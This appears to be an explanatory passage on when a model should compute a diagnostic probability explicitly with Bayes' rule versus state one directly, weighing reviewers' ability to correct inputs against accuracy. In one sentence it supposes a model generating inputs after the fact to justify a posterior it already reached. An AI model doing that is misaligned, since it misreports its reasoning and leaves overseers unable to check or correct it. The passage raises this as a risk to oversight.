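The best reason to prefer an explicit calculation, even when it is somewhat less accurate, is that people can correct it. A doctor who sees the likelihood of 0.20 can recognise it as too high, replace it with 0.05 and get a probability of 0.64. The correction then applies to every later patient who takes the test. If the model states only a final probability of 0.60, the doctor has no likelihood to correct. Suppose the explicit method adds 0.01 to the average Brier score, and correcting a wrong likelihood lowers the score by 0.110, as it does here. The explicit method then has the better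 average score if reviewers make a correction of that size in more than one case in 11.

The argument against using the less accurate method is that reviewers may not make those corrections. They may lack the time or a better estimate, or they may adjust the inputs until the result matches what they already believed. Meanwhile, the method's lower accuracy affects every patient. A calculation can also look more complete than it is. It leaves out any evidence for which nobody supplied a likelihood, and it may treat related findings as independent. If the model generated the inputs to support a posterior it had already produced, inspecting them reveals little about why it produced that posterior.

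The case for calculating a probability with Bayes' rule is strongest when outcomes arrive slowly and the inputs have published values, as with a rare disease and a well-studied test. A probability that the model states directly is easier to justify when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers and the model has a good record on recent cases, even if nobody can inspect how it reached the figure. A user who is able to use both methods can have a program calculate the probability from checked inputs, ask the model for its own estimate, and send the case to a person whenever the two fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.
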